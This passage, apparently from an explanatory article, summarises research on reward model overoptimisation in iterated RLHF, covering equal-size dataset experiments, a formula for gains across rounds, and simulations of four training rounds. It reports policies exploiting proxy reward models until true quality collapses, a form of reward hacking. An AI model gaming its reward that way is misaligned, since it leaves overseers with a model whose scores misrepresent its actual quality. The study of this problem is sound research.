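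To check that the benefit did not come just from more data, they trained two reward models on datasets of equal size. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original models. The other had about 15,000 of these comparisons, 15,000 of responses selected by best-of-N sampling and 15,000 of responses from policies trained in earlier rounds. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and annotators clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed dataset.

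Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, each round adds (d/k) × (α − β × log(d/k)). The total after k rounds is

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k),

so dividing the same distance into k rounds adds β × d × log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. New rounds would then offset part of the β term but leave the α term as it was, including the loss from random error. The prediction can't hold for any number of rounds, since it would make the gain unlimited, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

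Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. They compared three ways of choosing the proxy's training data: pooling the data from all rounds, sampling from every round to keep the dataset the same size, and using only the latest round.

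In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth, it stayed positive with all three methods. Two of the methods used no more comparisons in the fourth round than in the first, so new comparisons helped even without a larger dataset, as in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. Pooling worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, probably because by the fourth round it gave the reward model four times as much data as the other methods.

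Gains became small after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The slowdown resembles the shrinking gains in the formula, but the most successful version does not fit the formula's assumptions. It reset the policy to its starting point before each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Its improvement came from optimising the same initial policy against better reward models.

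Restarting was also the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimised usually did not recover, even with a new reward model, because its responses had become too uniform for further training to improve them much. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady progress on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Combining the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one when the proxies had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, it came close to the results of pooling the data.

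These models are very small by current standards, and the first-round proxies were trained on only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. The early gains may therefore be larger than a developer with a big initial dataset would see. Bai's team used a 52-billion-parameter policy and human annotators, so their comparison of equal-sized datasets is better evidence that fresh labels help at scale, though it does not show how many rounds are worth paying for.
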